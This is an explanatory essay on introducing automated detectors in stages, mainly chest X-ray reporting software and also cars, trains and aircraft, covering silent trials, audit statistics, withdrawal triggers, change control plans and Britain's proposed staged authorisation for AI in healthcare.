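Oxipit prescribes three stages for introducing ChestLink. A hospital first runs ChestLink on old X-rays to estimate how many the software could report alone. The software then writes preliminary reports, which people check, and later writes final ones. Many developers of other detectors add a silent trial before anyone uses the output. The conditions in the table are examples of what a careful hospital might require, not any regulator's rules.

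| Stage | Condition for starting | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective audit of stored X-rays | The software met the hospital's limits elsewhere | Serious misses stay below the limit on the hospital's own patients, and the software clears enough X-rays to be useful |
| Silent trial on live X-rays | The audit covered every scanner and clinic where the software will work | Live results agree with the audit for several months, including nights and weekends |
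| Draft reports that a radiologist checks | Radiologists know how to reject a draft and record the reason | Serious corrections are rare, and radiologists catch most errors that the hospital plants as a test |
| Unchecked reports on the clearest cases | The law allows them, and the hospital has an audit, withdrawal limits and radiologists in reserve | Audits and patients' later diagnoses stay within the limits |
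| Wider use, such as a new clinic or a higher threshold | The software has passed a silent trial in the new conditions | None, because monitoring continues |

A retrospective audit is quick, but it can make the software look better than it is, because whoever extracts the stored X-rays may leave out blurred ones or those with missing records. A silent trial includes everything the scanners produce. It also tests the connections between the hospital's computers, which can fail even if the detector works well.

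The draft-report stage tests how people and software work together. The Airlock programme found that users tend to scrutinise a system less as it proves reliable, so the results of this stage may become less informative over time. A fall in corrections could mean that the software has improved or that the radiologists have stopped looking closely, so the table requires planted errors.

Developers can also limit risk by restricting which patients the software covers. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied software used at two NHS trusts, Somerset from December 2022 and Calderdale and Huddersfield from March 2023. It scores only X-rays that family doctors request, and marks those with the lowest scores "High Confidence Normal". The trusts use this label as decision support. They could later let the software act without a human check on the same group of X-rays, without including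 emergency patients, who are more likely to be seriously ill.

Some detectors can't go through every stage. Nobody has time to check a car's decision to brake in an emergency, so emergency braking has no stage equivalent to the draft report. Engineers can instead begin with a warning to the driver, then allow gentle braking, and allow full braking only after they know how often the car would brake for no reason.

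### What a silent trial can measure

In a silent trial, radiologists still read every X-ray, so researchers can safely look for abnormal X-rays that the software would have wrongly cleared. Storey and colleagues did this for 12 months with version 2.38 of Annalise CXR Enterprise. The software found 97% of abnormal X-rays, but its specificity was only 35%. It classified 19.7% of all the X-rays as normal, and the radiologists agreed in cases that made up 18.5% of the total.

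The gap of about 1.2 percentage points amounts to some 750 X-rays that were classified as normal by the software but not in the reports. Experts identified only 31 of these as clinically significant misses, mostly subtle findings or ones that overlapped with other structures. Without the researchers' review, a hospital that counted disagreements automatically would have overestimated the number of dangerous misses by a factor of about 24.

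If the misses are independent, 31 serious misses among 12,422 X-rays called normal give an upper 95% confidence bound of about 0.34% on the serious miss rate. A hospital that accepts serious misses in up to 0.5% of cleared X-rays could move to the next stage on this evidence, but a hospital with a 0.2% limit could not.

The combined result is much weaker evidence about any single site. The five sites had 31 serious misses, an average of about six each. If the rate had been twice as high at one of them, the total would have risen only to about 37, and few people would have noticed anything unusual. A hospital outside the trial should expect its rate to differ somewhat from the average, and it still needs to test the detector on its own patients.

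A silent trial also can't measure what happens when people act on the output, even if it shows that the detector is perfectly accurate. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts. AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner. This sped up part of the process but did not significantly reduce the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. The wait for the X-ray report was evidently not the main cause of delay.

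Silent trials have a further limitation in cars because, unlike with X-rays, each decision can change what the software sees next. If the software misses a cyclist while running silently, the person driving still brakes, and everything the camera records afterwards depends on that braking. Engineers therefore have to simulate what the software would have done next.

### Ladders for cars, trains and aircraft

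Several industries have formal levels of automation. These mostly describe how work is divided between people and the system, rather than a sequence of tests that the system passes.

SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation for cars. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. The car steers or controls its speed at Level 1 and does both at Level 2, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions but may signal a person to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself in certain conditions, but does not need a person to take over. A Level 5 car can drive wherever a human could.

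SAE classes automatic emergency braking as Level 0, its lowest level of driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment, even though nobody checks its detector before the car brakes. The levels don't set a miss rate or crash rate, so a Level 4 car isn't necessarily safer than a Level 2 car.

Urban railways grade their automation by which jobs staff still do. At grade 1, a driver controls the train and automatic protection can stop it. At grade 2, the train runs itself between stations while a driver watches the track. At grade 3, an attendant elsewhere on the train replaces the driver, and at grade 4, no staff need to be on board.

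Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 removes the person who watches for obstacles. Many driverless metros use fences and platform doors to keep people off the track, so they don't need a learned detector. A main-line train that crosses roads and fields might need a very good one. The two trains would have the same grade, even though only the main-line train depends on a detector for its safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency divides machine-learning applications into three levels. At level 1 the software assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the software decides and acts with much less human involvement. The agency's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. It links the required evidence to the level and to how serious a failure could be, which brings it closer to an acceptance criterion than the automation levels for cars and trains. However, it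 doesn't give a permitted miss rate for, say, a detector that looks for other aircraft.

These ladders help people agree on who is responsible for what. If a manufacturer describes a car as Level 3, everybody knows that someone inside must be ready to drive. But whether a detector should get more authority depends on its record, and the ladders don't specify how long or how good that record must be.

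### Promotion after safe operation

*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows mathematically that a record without accidents can justify wider use under certain conditions, and that the record also limits how large the next step should be.

A simplified version of the argument starts with an engineer who is 90% sure that a car is good enough never to cause an accident over the period in question. The other 10% covers cars with some accident probability q per trip. As in the conservative calculations for testing, the engineer chooses whatever q gives the worst answer. Write a for the initial confidence of 90%. After n trips without an accident, the chance of at least one accident in the next m trips is

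(1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ].

A very large q is unlikely after a safe record, because the car would probably have crashed already. A very small q makes a crash unlikely in the next stage. The worst value lies somewhere in between and depends on how long the next stage is.

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of an accident during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the trips so far | 0.4% |
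| The same number of trips | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many trips | 7.3% |

Before its first trip, the car could have had a 10% chance of an accident. If the company doubles the total number of trips at each stage and no accident has happened so far, the chance of an accident in the next stage never exceeds 2.6%. A short trial protects the public much less if the company then expands tenfold.

The result depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from other evidence, such as the design and earlier tests. It also applies only if future trips resemble past ones. A year of safe driving in sunny Phoenix doesn't justify doubling the fleet by adding cars in snowy Minneapolis, where the accident probability may be different. The company would have to start again there with a small fleet, although it might reasonably start with more confidence than it had in Phoenix.

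A safe operating record is weakest as evidence for extending authority when a person supervised the operation. Suppose a safety driver prevents 99 of every 100 accidents that a car would cause. A million miles without an accident then show, at 95% confidence, that the car and driver together have at most about three accidents per million miles. The car alone could have 300 per million, or one every 3,300 miles. A company that removed the driver because of this record could increase the accident rate a hundredfold.

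A fairer accident count includes accidents that the driver prevented. Drivers often take over when they don't need to, so engineers replay each intervention in a simulator to check whether the car would have crashed. The result depends on how realistic the simulator is and how the engineers think other road users would have reacted. Counting interventions also leaves out dangerous errors that the driver overlooked and that caused no accident only by luck, for instance because a pedestrian jumped out of the way.

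The record from draft X-ray reports has the same gap. Radiologists' corrections show the errors they caught, but not the tumours that both they and the software missed. The size of the gap depends on how well the radiologists catch errors, so a hospital needs to measure that separately before it treats a low number of corrections as evidence of safety.

### What disappears when nobody checks

The hospital loses even the corrections once the software reports alone. Suppose it issues 10,000 unchecked "normal" reports a year, and 0.15% of them contain a serious miss, as in the large Birmingham test of ChestLink. That is 15 patients a year. If radiologists audit a random 5%, they read 500 of these X-rays and can expect to find

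500 × 0.0015 = 0.75

serious misses, assuming that they overlook none. If a new scanner doubles the rate, 30 patients a year will get a dangerously wrong report, but the audit's expected count rises only to 1.5. The table shows how likely each result is in one year.

| Serious misses the audit finds | Usual rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 22% |
| One | 35% | 33% |
| Two or more | 17% | 44% |

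No rule based on these counts works well. If the hospital suspends the software whenever the audit finds two serious misses, it will suspend it in about one normal year in six and still overlook a doubling in the rate of serious misses more than half the time. If it waits for three, it will overlook a doubling about four times in five.

To do better, the hospital needs an audit large enough to find more misses. Suppose the audit finds ten serious misses in a normal year, on average, and the hospital suspends the software if it finds 16 or more. The hospital would then suspend the software needlessly in about one year in 20, and would detect a doubling of the miss rate within a year 84% of the time. But finding ten serious misses would take about 6,700 audited X-rays, two thirds of all those the software reports, so the hospital would save little of the radiologists' time.

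A manufacturer can combine audits from many hospitals. If twenty hospitals each audit 500 X-rays, they would expect to find 15 serious misses in total, enough to detect a problem that a software update causes everywhere. The combined audit is much less sensitive to a faulty scanner at one hospital, because doubling that hospital's miss rate would add less than one expected miss to the total.

### Finding more of the misses

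Auditing the X-rays most likely to contain a miss makes better use of the radiologists' time. Suppose the 1,000 cleared X-rays with scores closest to the threshold contain half of the 15 serious misses. Auditing 500 of these would find 3.75 misses on average, five times as many as a random audit. The hospital would still need to sample the other 9,000, because otherwise it would never find the errors that the software makes with high confidence. It can combine the samples by weighting each audited X-ray by the number of X-rays it represents.

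Patients' later diagnoses can reveal misses without anybody rereading thousands of X-rays. The hospital could search its records for every patient who received a software-written "normal" report and was diagnosed with lung cancer within the following year. If two thirds of the serious misses turn up this way, the search would find ten of the 15, as many as an audit of 6,700 X-rays would find. A radiologist would have to check the original X-ray of each patient found, since some tumours may not have been visible at the time.

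Follow-up is slow, however. A tumour that the software misses in January might not appear in the records until November, and by then the software may have missed many more. Some patients will also have moved to another hospital. Follow-up is therefore better for checking whether a stage was safe than for stopping a sudden failure.

Engineers can get a faster warning by watching quantities that change along with the miss rate. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) discuss safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to test whether a claim in a safety case still holds. Their example is an automated car at a pedestrian crossing. The probability that the detector misses a pedestrian is critical, but the car can't measure it while driving because it has no record of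 the pedestrians it missed. They suggest substitutes, such as disagreement among several networks that analyse the same scene, along with the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

Take the earlier detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 25% in fog, or about 1% overall when 2% of encounters happen in fog. If the car moves to a city where 6% do, the rate becomes

0.06 × 25% + 0.94 × 0.5% = 2.0%.

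By counting foggy encounters, the company can learn that its miss rate has probably doubled before it knows of a single miss. This works only for conditions already known to be dangerous. Disagreement among networks covers more situations, but networks trained on the same images may all confidently miss the same person. While people are still verifying the detector's output, engineers should therefore check that any substitute for the miss rate rises when misses do.

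A hospital can easily track the share of X-rays that the software clears. If the software normally clears 20% of 1,000 X-rays a week, random variation will usually leave the weekly share between 17.5% and 22.5%, so a jump to 25% would stand out. The cause might be harmless, such as a clinic starting to screen healthy workers, but radiologists could check a sample the same week. A stable share doesn't prove the software is safe, because extra misses can replace some of the correct clearances without changing the total.

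### When to withdraw authority

Before the software starts, a hospital should decide what will make it return to human reading. Otherwise, managers who have come to rely on the software can explain away each bad result. Some triggers require no statistics. The hospital can return to human reading whenever it replaces a scanner, installs a new software version or finds that the software is analysing a kind of X-ray it is not approved for.

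A suspension trigger based on counted misses trades one error against another, much as the detector's own threshold does. In the audit that expects ten serious misses a year, suspending the software at 13 instead of 16 would catch a doubling of the miss rate 96% of the time rather than 84%, but it would also suspend unchanged software in about one year in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption a suspension causes, which may be little if it lasts only until radiologists have reviewed the recent misses.

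A single serious miss can justify suspending the software if its cause will recur. If the software overlooked a tumour because a new scanner darkens the edges of the image, other patients with tumours in the same place are in danger too. But the hospital accepted about 15 serious misses a year when it approved unchecked reports, so it wouldn't make sense to suspend the software after every one. Radiologists should therefore investigate why each miss happened as well as count it.

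A system can be returned to an earlier, supervised stage without being switched off. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation but left its permit to test with a safety driver in place.

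A hospital can return to human reading only if it still has enough radiologists. Ten thousand X-rays a year are about 40 each working day. If the hospital has cut the posts that covered this work, suspending the software will create a backlog, and patients with tumours will wait longer for a diagnosis. Managers may therefore hesitate to suspend software they suspect is faulty. Vara's runtime monitor likewise protects patients only if radiologists are available to take over.

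The hospital also has to decide what to do about reports it has already sent. If an audit in June detects a problem that began with a scanner upgrade in March, patients from those three months may have wrong reports. The hospital can find and reread those X-rays quickly if it has recorded which scanner, software version and threshold it used for each one.

### Approving updates in advance

Suspending a detector after every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing known errors, so regulators have begun to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how it will show that each one is safe. The MHRA published five principles for such plans in 2023 with its American and Canadian counterparts. Under these principles, for example, a plan should cover specific changes and include evidence that the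 benefits outweigh the risks.

A manufacturer might get permission to retrain its software for a new scanner, on condition that the new version misses none of 300 abnormal X-rays from that scanner. That result would be enough to show a miss rate below about 1%. The permission wouldn't cover a use the manufacturer hadn't mentioned, such as reading X-rays of children.

It is hard to decide which changes are minor enough for advance approval. The Airlock report, as quoted by BioSpace, concludes that regulators can't judge a change's significance from its type alone. Moving a threshold changes a single number, but it could double the misses in a hospital where nobody checks the reports. Retraining the whole network might do less harm in a hospital where a radiologist reads everything.

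A short silent trial can test an update without much reading by radiologists if the old and new versions analyse the same X-rays. Suppose that, out of 10,000 X-rays, the new version clears 200 that the old version would have sent to a radiologist. Radiologists have to read only these 200 to find the misses that the update would add. They can also read the X-rays that only the old version cleared, to find the misses that the update would prevent. Neither check finds tumours that both versions miss, but the update doesn't affect those.

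### The British plan for learner plates

In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up, recommended that Britain authorise new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares these staged authorisations to the "L-plates" on learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation after the model had proved safe and effective in practice.

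The Commission wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers would also have ways to report declining performance and could face fines for breaking the law. Eastern Eye reports that the MHRA could withdraw approval from a product that stopped working effectively. The sixth recommendation, described in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, would introduce predetermined change control plans.

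Staged authorisation appeals to people who otherwise disagree. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the current rules inadequate for ensuring safety and performance. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by techUK, which represents technology companies, notes that two thirds of industry respondents thought the rules restricted innovation. Stages can bring products to patients sooner while requiring more evidence later. These two aims conflict when the early evidence is ambiguous, which will often happen if dangerous errors are rare. The MHRA's announcement sets no error rates for promotion or withdrawal.

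The source of the early evidence also matters. HTN describes a route through healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. This sensibly protects the first patients, but well-prepared hospitals may have newer scanners and more staff to investigate errors. A product that does well there could still fail in a poorly equipped hospital, so it should pass a silent trial at each new kind of site.

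Monitoring how well the software works for particular groups of patients will be harder still. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the Commission wants manufacturers to keep measuring how well products work for different populations. If one patient in ten belongs to some group, the audit of 500 X-rays would include about 50 from that group, with an expected 0.075 serious misses among them. Only national data or long follow-up could reveal that the software was failing these patients.

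The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Mills & Reeve expect draft guidance on managing changes by December and a full timetable in spring 2027. The response doesn't change the law immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). British law currently rules out X-ray reports that no person has checked, and it isn't clear that fuller authorisation would ever include them, because the Commission found that public support depends on meaningful human oversight.
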